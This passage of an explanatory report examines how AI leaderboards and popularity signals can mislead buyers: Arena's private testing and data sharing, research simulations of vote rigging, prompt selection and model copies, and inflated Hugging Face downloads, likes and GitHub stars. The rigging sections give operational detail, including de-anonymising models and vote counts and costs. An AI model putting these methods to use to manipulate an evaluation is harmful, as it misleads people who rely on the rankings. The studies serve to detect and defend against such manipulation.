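Luck accounts for less of the lead when the variants differ more. Arena sees the part that isn't luck as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is reasonable if the insurer wants what Arena's voters want. But if it wants short, accurate letters, the variant that wins on Arena may be worse for it than one the model maker discarded.

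The two sides dispute the size of the whole effect, mostly because they make different assumptions. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of models with an average score of 1,200. They report in one place that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. Those results require the measured scores to have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, respectively. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives about 14 points for 50 equally good variants with 3,000 votes each, so Arena's figure is plausible for luck alone, but it leaves out the gain from choosing among variants that differ in quality.

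Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the live site. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. Arena was right, and chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. But a company that can publish the higher of two scores still gains from that noise, by about six points on average in this case.

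Two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine models ranked between them. Cohere had considered both good enough for its final round of candidates. Chance alone would rarely produce a 38-point gap with these intervals, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring one. Companies often finish development with several versions, each slightly better at different tasks, and can use private arena scores to choose which one to release.

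### Who gets the battles and the data

Private tests also give companies data, because a maker can see the prompts that Arena sends to its models through its own API. Singh and colleagues found that Cohere received 5.9% of prompts when it had one variant on the site and 19.4% when it had three. A maker whose model runs on another company's servers can only use public data or ask Arena for 20% of the data from its own model's battles.

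| Group | Estimated share of arena data, January 2024 to March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Proprietary models | 61.4% |
| of which OpenAI | 20.4% |
| of which Google | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

Arena put the share of open models at 40.9% and objected that the 8.8% it attributed to the study left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. The figures differ largely because Singh and colleagues use "open-source" for a narrower group than models with downloadable weights. Their two open groups add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Neither side disputes that a few large companies received much of the data.

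Arena showed Google and OpenAI models more often than those of some competitors. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with peaks of 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. Arena replied that it favours the best models whoever makes them, but this still gives companies already at the top the most data for improving their next model.

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had, without notice, almost stopped including 205 of 243 models in battles, though its code listed only 47 as retired. About 88% of open-weight models had been retired or become inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. That difference is modest, and the lack of notice seems the more serious fault. In its reply, Arena did not dispute the count and promised to mark retired models clearly.

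Removing a model can distort the scores of others if the prompts change later. Singh and colleagues simulated four models, A to D, over 2,000 battles that shifted gradually from one kind of task to another. B beat D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. When they removed D halfway through, B's early wins still counted, and B never faced D on the task where D was stronger. B and C ended up ranked too high, and A and D too low. The simulation shows that the problem can occur, but it used only four models and extreme reversals, so it can't show how much the problem affected Arena's real ranking.

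### Training on arena data

Singh and colleagues tested whether training on arena data helps a model. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model in the same way, except that arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training material. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

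| Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The training apparently made the model better at the kinds of requests Arena's visitors make, without adding general knowledge. But MMLU is a narrow check, because a model could become more helpful in conversation without knowing more facts.

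Repeated prompts probably contributed to the gain. In about 197,000 single-turn conversations that Cohere received from Arena, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. A company can also benefit without training on the prompts directly, for example by writing artificial ones like them.

The study reports the result as a 112% relative gain, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that the result is not reliable evidence about its own ranking, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and no human voters. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation comes from models that had not all been trained specifically for the test, so it may not hold for a model that was. Kargi and Salinas found that AI judges tend to exaggerate the gaps between models. Arena was right that nobody should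 expect the same gain among human voters.

Arena's own results now support the broader charge that training on arena data raises a model's rank. In October 2026, Arena reported training image models on 5 million of its own votes and explicit scoring rules. The method raised FLUX.2-dev to second place on its live text-to-image ranking. The rules may account for part of the gain, and the result may not hold for text models, but this time the ranking was based on votes from real people.

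### The rules as of April 2026

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those from private tests, and to limit how many variants a company can test, perhaps to three at once. They also asked it to retire open and proprietary models at equal rates, give extra battles to the models with the least certain scores, and list every model it removes. Arena's policy, last updated on 30 April 2026, includes some of these changes.

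| Charge | Current rule | Does the rule answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| The ranked model differs from the released one | Makers of early releases must confirm in writing that the two are identical | Largely |
| The best of many variants has a lucky score | The score stays "preliminary" until enough fresh votes arrive after release | Yes, if buyers heed the label |
| Companies can test many variants and hide the weak ones | Makers may test several, with no fixed limit, and Arena shares the results privately | No |
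| Arena retires models without notice | A public list records retired models | Yes, though no rule requires equal rates |
| Large companies receive more battles and data | New and leading models may get extra battles, and makers receive conversation data from private tests | No |

Arena requires the written confirmation only for what it calls a public early release, in which the maker offers the model in Arena's direct chat and publicly promises general access within two weeks of the score. If the version released later is different, Arena takes the model off the ranking until it can be retested. A company that tests a model under an anonymous label and then releases it in the ordinary way does not have to sign anything.

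These rules would probably have stopped Meta from listing the experimental Maverick, but the older rules should have too. Arena said in its 2025 reply that it had always published results only for publicly available models, yet it had ranked one that the public could not download. The new confirmation at least makes it harder for a company to say it misunderstood the rules.

Arena now applies the "preliminary" label to more models than it first proposed. In 2025 it planned to use the label only when a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule covers every model that its maker tested anonymously before release, but does not specify how many fresh votes are needed to remove the label. The insurer should ignore a lead of 10 or 20 points until Arena removes the label.

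A maker can still withdraw an unreleased model before Arena has enough votes to rate it. Arena has a fair reason to keep some tests private, since companies would be reluctant to try unfinished models if every poor score became public. The policy does not require disclosure of how many variants were tested for each release, but Arena could publish that number without the scores, so that readers could estimate how much of the winning score might be due to luck.

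### Who pays Arena

When LMArena announced its first investment in May 2025, it pledged to remain "neutral, open, community-driven." That September it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI labs and other companies detailed analyses based on the votes and conversations of LMArena's users. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reports in *$100M in eight months* that annualized revenue (the recent rate of sales scaled up to a full year) reached $100 million by June 2026. Constantin (2026) explains in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that customers pay for what they use, so this income can fall quickly if they test less.

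Arena raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion in January 2026 (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*). In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led that round (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

Arena therefore earns money from some of the companies it ranks. Sacra, which analyses private companies, reports that customers pay according to the number of battles, votes and prompts, so Arena earns more when labs test more. A limit of three variants per company could reduce its revenue. Labs also learn from the service in detail what Arena's voters like, which is what they need to know to tune a model for those voters.

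The main counterargument is that Arena would destroy its business if it sold places in the ranking. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026) presents Arena's independence as the core of what it offers. Competing labs would have good reason to expose any favour shown to a rival. Fees from Arena's paid service also can't explain the unequal treatment that Singh and colleagues found, because their data end in April 2025, five months before the service began.

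None of this evidence shows that a payment has ever changed a score. The conflict of interest is more likely to affect the rules, such as how many variants a lab may test and how much data it gets back. Arena could calculate every score honestly and still choose rules that suit its largest customers. Outsiders would not see this in its published code. They would need to know how many private tests each company runs and how much it pays for them.

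## How votes, prompts and entries can be rigged

A company that tests many variants on Arena, or tunes a model to suit Arena's voters, is mostly acting within the rules. Someone could also cheat by casting false votes, asking questions that favor one model, or entering copies of models to change how other models rank. All three methods worked when researchers simulated them with Arena's data.

### How well anonymity protects a vote

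Anyone who wants to help a particular model must first recognise its anonymous answers, and the easiest way is to ask the model who it is. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) asked seven models "Who are you?", and each gave its own name or its maker's over 90% of the time. Arena discards votes on answers that reveal the model's identity, so this trick would achieve little there.

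Word choice can also reveal which model wrote an answer. The same researchers collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers that only counted words. With the best kinds of prompt, such as maths problems or questions in Chinese, a classifier could tell with over 95% accuracy whether a given model had written an answer, compared with 50% for guessing.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, took on the harder task of identifying which of 25 models wrote an answer. Their classifier was right 79% of the time on prompts it had not seen in training. It also identified the model correctly for 328 of 360 real Arena answers by three of the models.

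Proprietary models are harder to recognise without this kind of training. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tried to identify which open-weight model had written an answer by checking which one assigned its wording the highest probability. For most of these models, over 80% of the identifications were correct. For three of OpenAI's proprietary models, the researchers could only compare the answer with a new one from the same model, and 40–50% of the identifications were correct, compared with 25% for guessing.

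A model's maker has the most to gain from rigging and can also get around Arena's anonymity most easily. It can record every answer its API sends out and check whether the one on the screen is among them.

### How many false votes it takes

Huang, Nasr and colleagues simulated an attack on a record of 1.7 million real votes. The simulated attacker voted for the target model whenever a classifier identified it and skipped all other battles.

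| Target model | Change in rank | False votes | Battles the rigger had to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4th to 1st | 1,880 | 120,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The rigger needs few votes but many battles, because any one model appears in only about 1.6% of them. That rarity also makes the classifier less useful than its 95% accuracy suggests. If it wrongly flags 5% of the battles without the target model, about three in four of the battles it flags will be false positives. The vote counts in the table seem to leave out the votes the rigger would cast by mistake in those battles.

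On a site with no defences, the attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for training the classifiers. Arena already had some protection against bots, so the real cost would have been higher.

Min and colleagues found a way to use the battles that the first method skips. In a Bradley-Terry ranking, a vote between two other models can still help the target. For example, if the model just above the target loses to a third model, its score falls and the target may overtake it. With 20,000 battles, voting in all of them raised a model by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 for voting only when the target appeared. Even when the target never appeared, the method raised it by 5 or 6 places. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by only about one place.

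Those results are for a rigger who knew every model's name. In a more realistic test with 25 models and a classifier that sometimes misidentified them, the average gain was 5 places for a rigger with the full voting record and 3 for one who saw only the public scores. Oyarhoseini and colleagues have since moved chosen models in the ranking with fewer votes than this method needs.

These simulations used the site's data from 2024 and early 2025, and the text ranking now has more than five times as many votes. But a new model's score is still easy to manipulate, because the model has few votes of its own. Suppose a model has won half of its first 3,000 battles. A hundred false wins would raise its score by about 11 points, which is most of the gap between first and tenth place in early September. After 10,000 battles, the same false wins would raise its score by about 3.5 points.

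### Votes, prompts and copies

Fleisig and colleagues published the broadest test of rigging in November 2026. Using about 100,000 public Arena votes on 55 models, they tried to raise each model's rank in turn by adding up to 10,000 votes or up to ten copies of another model.

| Method | Largest rise | How common large rises were |
|---|---|---|
| False votes, with the best choice calculated each time | 20 places | 23 models rose more than 10 places |
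| False votes, following a simple rule | 15 places | 21 models rose more than 10 places |
| Prompts chosen to suit the model | 15 places | Several models reached the top five |
| Copies of another model | 15 places | Most rises were between 1 and 7 places |
| Copies and chosen prompts together | 45 places | 9 models rose more than 10 places |

Under the simple rule, the rigger votes for the target model if it appears and otherwise for the worse answer, so the rigger has to recognise only one model. This rule moved 15 models into the top five. The calculated votes moved only eight there but produced the largest single rise.

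A rigger can raise a model's rank by choosing prompts. They find a subject or language in which the model does unusually well, ask many questions about it and vote honestly, without having to recognise any model. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th with prompts in Hungarian, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38th to 23rd with prompts in Croatian. As few as 500 prompts changed some models' ranks.

These gains may be partly luck. Fleisig and colleagues copied existing battles instead of collecting new votes, and some languages had as few as 20 battles. If a model had won most of those by chance, the copying repeated those lucky wins hundreds of times. Gains were indeed larger when the chosen language had fewer battles. But grouping prompts by traits such as creativity or mathematics, which presumably gives much larger groups, still produced rises of up to 14 places.

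A rigger can raise a target model's rank by entering extra copies of a third model that the target beats more easily than its rivals do. One model rose from 19th to 4th this way. The 45-place rise, an extreme case, needed both copies and chosen prompts. In a list of 55 models, that model must have started 46th or lower and finished in the top ten.

The easiest models to move with false votes or copies were those just below a cluster of similar scores. The top ten models in Arena's November ranking form such a cluster.

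For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues did not test these attacks on the live site. Their main results also assume that the rigger can identify the models. In their simulations, the number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. If that also holds for Arena's 9.24 million text votes, the largest attacks would take over 900,000 false votes, and raising a model two or three places would take up to 185,000. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest dataset they tested was only twice the size of the original. Arena's smaller rankings are more exposed because those for code and search have about as many votes as the dataset in the study, and the French one had only about half as many in December 2025.

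### Why a copy of one model can help another

All these methods work because a Bradley-Terry ranking behaves like a Borda count, an election method that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Applied to models, a Borda count ranks them by their average win rate, so a model's place depends partly on which other models are included.

Suppose four models, A, B, C and D, have equal numbers of battles. A and B each win half their battles against each other, but A does better than B against C, and B does better than A against D.

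| | Against each other | Against C | Against D | Average | Average after adding a copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 55% | 61.7% | 66.3% |
| B | 50% | 60% | 80% | 63.3% | 62.5% |

Suppose model B leads an arena's ranking. Someone then enters an exact copy of model C, so each model's result against C counts twice, and model A takes the lead. Nobody has changed a vote, and A and B still win equally often against each other.

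False votes change the same average, since a vote for C against B lowers B's win rate. Selecting prompts also changes it, by adding more of the battles that A tends to win. Arena's lower weight for frequent pairings would not stop someone from adding copies of a model, because each copy creates new pairings.

The example depends on A having a particular advantage over C. If a single strength number predicted every result, as Bradley-Terry assumes, the better model would do better against every opponent, and adding copies of one opponent could change the order only by chance.

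Real elections have the same problem. Fleisig and colleagues cite research on Kiribati, which uses the Borda count in some elections. Voters there have ranked candidates dishonestly and factions have put up extra candidates, and both tactics worked.

### Near-copies of a maker's own model

A maker can also gain by entering several copies of its own model, even if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds perfectly. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, call this the "lottery ticket" effect. Each copy gets its own random set of votes, and the maker can advertise whichever copy ranks highest. Suppose ten makers each enter one equally good model, so each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies instead of one, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

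Chance plays the same role as in private testing, but here all the copies stay in the public ranking. Instead of exact copies, a maker could enter several versions saved at different points in the same training run, which would be hard for Arena to detect.

Hays and colleagues simulated the effect by treating Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths and generating new votes from them. Some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. Gains were larger in rankings with few votes per pair of models, including those for coding and expert prompts.

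Makers already enter several similar versions of one model for ordinary reasons, which also gives them several chances at a high rank. Seven of the top ten entries in early September were Claude models, including two settings each of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The settings can change the answers, so these entries are not copies, and there is no sign that Anthropic entered them to exploit luck.

Hays and colleagues propose that each maker rank its own models in advance. A model could then never score higher than one its maker had placed above it. Suppose a maker enters two copies of a model and ranks the first higher. If the first scores 1,495 and the second 1,507, the second's score is lowered to 1,495. The maker has to rank the copies before the votes arrive, so the extra copy gives it almost no advantage.

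This rule can lower a good model's score if its maker is unsure which of its models is better and guesses wrong. Some makers would also have a reason to lie. For example, a maker that wanted to lead the open-weight models might rank its open model above a better proprietary one, so that bad luck for the proprietary model couldn't lower the open model's score. Hays and colleagues suggest ignoring the maker's order once the models' confidence intervals no longer overlap.

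### What the defences cost

In January 2025, Arena already had rate limits and checks for bots and malicious users, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to block automated visitors. Logins force a rigger to obtain many accounts, especially if each account can cast only a few votes. But people may ask different questions when they are no longer anonymous. Strict limits also affect honest users. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest a possible cap at the median user's activity, which would restrict up to half of all users.

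Arena could also ignore repeated prompts entirely, which would go further than its current filter for duplicates. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that a rigger would then have to train a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each. The 45,000 battles needed to move Gemini from second to first would cost about $99,000. This may overestimate the cost, since the classifier Min and colleagues built also worked on new prompts.

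Anomaly tests flag people whose votes differ from the usual pattern. They catch careless riggers, but a careful one can evade them by voting in line with the public ranking whenever the targeted model isn't in the matchup. Min and colleagues found that when riggers cast about 20% of their votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the gain in rank shrank by less than 15%. Arena could publish slightly wrong scores and watch for voters who follow the errors, but those scores would also mislead buyers.

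Min and colleagues tested a filter against surprising results, which dropped every vote in which a model with at least a 70% expected win rate lost. Rigging still raised the promoted model by six or seven places. Such a filter would also discard honest votes for a model that was better than its current score suggested.

These checks do little against rigging through the choice of prompts, because the votes are honest. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and weighting each group equally, so that thousands of questions in Hungarian can't dominate the scores. But a language with 20 battles would then count as much as English, which would make the scores noisier and less representative of what people ask.

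Fleisig and colleagues tested harmonic weights as a defence against copies of other models. These weights count wins by strong models more heavily. At full strength, a win by the tenth-ranked model counts a tenth as much as a win by the first. At three-quarters strength, the largest rise from adding copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average of the best rises available to each model went up slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The weights therefore prevent extreme jumps but not small ones. They also reverse the order of about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models. Half strength may be the better compromise, because the largest rise was 10 places and the average fell to 2.63.

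### Who would gain

Model makers have the most obvious motive to rig the rankings, because a high rank brings publicity and can help them raise money. Traders on prediction markets also have a motive. They buy contracts that pay out if a certain event happens, and some of these contracts depend on who leads Arena's text ranking.

Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* contract pays $1 if a named model is ranked first at 10 a.m. Eastern Time on a set date. Polymarket's contract names a company instead, and the exchange checks the ranking at noon, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026). Both use the ranking without style control. The trading app Robinhood has offered a weekly version, described in its *Best AI this week* (2026).

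A trader who wanted to cheat would only need to change the leader briefly, at a time known in advance, and the amounts involved are large enough to tempt someone. DeFi Rate's monthly figures for Polymarket total about $202 million from August 2025 to October 2026, peaking at $36.3 million in December 2025. These figures measure trading, so they overstate what anyone could win. By October 2026, monthly trading had fallen to $4.2 million on Polymarket, and it was under $100,000 on Kalshi.

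Rigging the result would have been difficult in November. On the 24th, Google's three leading models scored 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523 without style control. Moving the second model above the first would have changed the result on Kalshi, but Google would still have won on Polymarket.

Trading on inside information may be a more practical way to cheat. Model makers learn their private test scores before the public does, and Arena's staff can see every score. The rules in Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1550 on Text Arena?* bar Arena's employees, and anyone else with important non-public information, from trading. Traders can also profit honestly by reading the rankings more carefully than others do. Raab (2025) reported that one trader made $10,000 in a few hours in August 2025 after noticing that people had misread a ranking site that seemed to favour GPT-5.

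### What has actually happened

None of these studies documents a real case of vote rigging on Arena. In a note to the paper by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, Arena said it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate its ranking. The researchers had told Arena about the weakness in August 2024, and two members of Arena's team were among the paper's authors.

This is weak reassurance now, because the note dates from January 2025, before most of the trading on Polymarket, and a careful rigger would look much like an ordinary voter. Arena later added a filter for arbitrary voters, but there is no mention of organised cheating in the changelog, so it is unclear whether the filter catches it.

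The evidence about entries is firmer. Singh and colleagues submitted identical models to Arena as an experiment, and Arena accepted the copies and ranked them separately.

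## How downloads, likes and stars are counted and inflated

Inflating a download count is easier than rigging an arena, because it takes only repeated requests for a public file. Ordinary software makes such requests routinely, without anyone meaning to cheat. This matters if the insurer wants to keep claim files in-house by running an open-weight model on its own servers, because it will see downloads and likes next to each model's name when it searches Hugging Face.

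### What a download counter records

A large model can consist of dozens of files, so Hugging Face normally counts only requests for one small settings file, `config.json`, according to its *Models Download Stats*. Every request for that file adds a download, including a HEAD request, which asks for information about a file without fetching it. A program that already has the model can therefore raise the count by checking for a newer version. But Hugging Face counts every file separately in GGUF, a format people often use to run models on their own computers, so copying a folder with ten GGUF versions of a model adds ten downloads.

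Hugging Face's public downloads figure covers the previous 30 days, as Friedman explains in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. There is also an all-time count, which should never fall, but a user who recorded it daily found that it sometimes did, as described in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*. Hugging Face may have later removed some downloads from the count.

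Hugging Face counts repeated downloads of a model by the same user separately, according to its *Publisher Analytics*. Publishers can pay to see how many different users downloaded their models, but others see only the total. For datasets, Hugging Face counts all requests from one IP address within five minutes as a single download, according to *Datasets Download Stats*.

Suppose a software company's test server downloads model A 200 times a day for a month, once for every change its programmers make. In the same month, 200 people download model B once each because they want to use it.

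| Counting rule | Model A: one server, 30 days | Model B: 200 people |
|---|---|---|
| Every request (Hugging Face's rule for models) | 6,000 | 200 |
| One per address every five minutes (its rule for datasets) | 6,000 if the fetches are evenly spaced | 200 |
| One per user per day | 30 | 200 |
| One per user | 1 | 200 |

By the public count, model A looks 30 times as popular as model B. The five-minute rule would not correct this, because the fetches come about seven minutes apart if they are evenly spaced. Counting each user once a day puts model B ahead, but a company that rents test servers by the hour could still be counted as many users.

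Many downloads are automated. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) notes that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, automatically fetches a small, old model called OPT-125M whenever its developers run certain tests. In July 2026, the most downloaded model in Friedman's data had 255.4 million downloads in 30 days, or nearly 100 a second, so most of those requests must have come from machines.

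In an older forum thread, *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, jodiak asked why a private model that nobody had used showed 11 downloads. The reply confirmed that Hugging Face's own service for trying out models had raised the counter.

Other habits make the count too low. If the insurer downloads a model once and 5,000 employees use that copy, the count rises by one. The count also leaves out people who use copies kept by cloud companies or download models from other sites, such as China's ModelScope.

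Package registries, from which programmers install software, have much the same problem. They count file downloads, so a test server that reinstalls a package for every test raises the total each time. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, shows the number of "pulls", or downloads, for each model in its library. A pull is evidence that someone downloaded the model, but not that they kept using it.

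Likes on Hugging Face and stars on GitHub are closer to votes, because a user has to click a button. But clicking takes little effort, and people often do it when a model is new. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, drew over 13,000 likes in its first month and almost 19,000 in under three months, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. About two-thirds of the likes came in the first month, before many companies could have finished a trial.

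### What corrected counts show about open models

Models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads among models of known size, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%, according to Hugging Face's summer 2026 figures, reported in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Many of the small models sort or search text instead of generating it, so they aren't candidates for writing the insurer's letters.

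Two recent studies tried to get a more meaningful picture, with quite different corrections.

| | Longpre and colleagues | Lambert and Brand |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 2020 to August 2025 | November 2023 to March 2026 |
| Models | 851,000 of all kinds | About 1,500 language models |
| Repeated downloads | One per user per day | All count, with unusual spikes filtered out of the data before July 2025 |
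| Old models | A download counts only within a year of the model's creation, in the main rankings | All count |
| China against the United States | 17.1% against 15.8% of downloads of the past year's models | 1.15 billion against 723 million downloads in total |

Longpre and colleagues could remove repeated downloads because they had access to Hugging Face's internal records. They also dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. They introduced the one-year limit because old software kept loading models from before 2023 that hardly anyone was really using. This limit could also remove some real use, since a company that is happy with a two-year-old model has no reason to replace it.

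For *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) selected models by hand to exclude small specialised ones. They found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025 and led by 428 million by March 2026. Most of that lead built up after they stopped filtering out download spikes, so automated downloads may have increased it. Lambert and Brand respond that other evidence of use supports the same conclusion.

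The studies agree that China has moved ahead but differ on which Chinese company leads. Longpre and colleagues found that DeepSeek had 9.6% of the downloads of recent models and Alibaba's Qwen had 4.6%. Lambert and Brand put Qwen far ahead, with 325 million downloads by September 2025, compared with 128 million for DeepSeek four months later.

The counting rules probably explain much of this reversal. Qwen's lead depends heavily on small models, which programmers like to use in automated tests, and Longpre and colleagues counted each user only once a day. They also credited a repackaged model to whoever repackaged it. One such group, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of recent downloads, more than DeepSeek and Qwen combined, and some of these would otherwise count for the original makers. Buyers therefore need to know who counted the downloads and how in order to interpret a claim that a model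 family is "the most downloaded".

Lambert and Brand propose a fairer comparison between models of different sizes, which they call the Relative Adoption Metric:

score = a model's downloads t days after release / downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age

Their size classes range from under 1 billion parameters to over 250 billion. They compare each model's downloads with tenth place in its class instead of the class average because one very popular model can multiply the average. For example, Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads 30 days after its release, and tenth place in its class was 500,000, so it scored 4.8.

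The adjustment makes a large difference. By May 2026, the tiny Qwen3-0.6B had 108 million downloads, about 9 times as many as the tenth-place model in its size class (11.8 million). OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million, about 11 times as many as tenth place in its class (3.5 million). On these all-time totals, which ignore the models' ages, the larger model was slightly more popular for its size, although it had only about a third as many downloads.

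The metric can't distinguish downloads by people from downloads by test servers, so a model that programmers often use in tests will still score too high. Early scores can also mislead. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below tenth place for as long as Lambert and Brand tracked its score, but by late May its 16 million downloads were the fourth-highest total in its class.

Companies' own announcements are even harder to compare. In August 2026, Alibaba claimed over 3 billion downloads in six months. Fortune (2026) reported this claim alongside Hugging Face's figures for that year, which were 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Alibaba's total averages about 500 million a month, more than three times what Lambert and Brand counted for Qwen in February. Growth may explain part of the difference, but Alibaba may also have included other download sites and kinds of model. Alibaba also claimed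 more than 300,000 derivatives, models that other people have built from Qwen. According to 凤凰网, Hugging Face's autumn report put the number at just over 170,000.

### Fake stars on GitHub

Some inflation is deliberate. Sellers offer GitHub stars in batches of 50 or 100, and some developers trade stars with one another. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched for them among 326 million stars that users had given between July 2019 and December 2024. Their program, StarScout, looked for two patterns:

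- **Low activity.** An account stars a single project, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and never does anything else. StarScout ignored these accounts unless a project had at least 50 of them, because real people also sign up and lose interest.
- **Lockstep.** A group of at least 50 accounts stars the same set of at least 10 projects, and each project gets stars from at least half the group within 30 days. A seller who has promised quick delivery can hardly avoid this pattern.

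StarScout flagged about 6 million stars as suspect. Some were on popular projects that had probably not bought any, since fake accounts also star well-known projects to look normal. He et al. therefore kept only projects where suspect stars made up over 10% of the lifetime total and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up more than half of that month's total. This left 18,617 projects and about 301,000 accounts.

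Nobody outside GitHub can prove that a particular star is fake, but two checks support StarScout's method. It found 81% of the projects in a malware campaign that other researchers had already exposed. By January 2025, 90% of the projects on its final list had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars.

The practice grew quickly in 2024. In July, about one in six projects that received at least 50 stars had a suspected campaign. Judging by their names, most of the deleted projects were probably malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. Among the surviving projects that He and colleagues examined, AI was the largest category after spam and malware, and it included many startups' products. An insurer choosing software to run its model could easily come across one of these AI projects.

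He and colleagues also tested whether fake stars attract real ones. They compared each project's new stars with its real and fake stars in earlier months.

| Time after the stars arrive | New real stars after 10% more real stars | New real stars after 10% more fake stars |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 3.6% more | 0.7% more |
| Two months | 1.5% more | 0.3% more |
| Later | 1.0% more | 0.4% fewer |

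Fake stars had about a fifth of the benefit of real ones, and that benefit was gone after two months. The later decline doesn't prove that buying stars harms a project, because developers who buy stars may also neglect their software, which alone would put people off. But even a brief benefit is enough for a malware author, who needs only a few days of attention. Most of the suspect projects were active for less than ten days.

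### A malicious model at the top of the trending list

Hugging Face had a similar case in May 2026. Someone had copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model into a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. Users who followed its instructions ran a file that, on Windows computers, secretly installed a program to steal passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and login sessions. The security firm HiddenLayer discovered the fake and reported it to Hugging Face, which removed it (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, 2026).

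By then the repository was first on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer concluded that these numbers were almost certainly inflated, and the account names are good evidence that the likes were. All but ten of the 667 names followed one of two patterns: 504 combined a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits.

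The download count is harder to interpret because it includes both automated requests and downloads by real victims. HiddenLayer's article gives no estimate of how many people ran the file.

The fake Privacy Filter needed fewer than 700 accounts to gain likes faster than Qwen3.8-27B did in its first month. Qwen3.8-27B averaged around 430 likes a day in that month, and its popularity grew faster than that of any earlier model on the site. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with nearly identical malicious code under another account, which was followed by some of the accounts that had liked the fake. Some of these repositories were named after well-known models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

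The insurer would have been safer checking the publisher instead of relying on popularity, because likes don't show who runs an account. OpenAI's website links to its official account, which is not Open-OSS.

### How visible counts change what people choose

Even honest counts can exaggerate differences in quality, because people use the counts to decide what to try. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, often called the Music Lab experiment. About 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked.

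Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly split this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. Because the worlds had the same songs and similar visitors, any differences between them had to come from chance and from people following one another.

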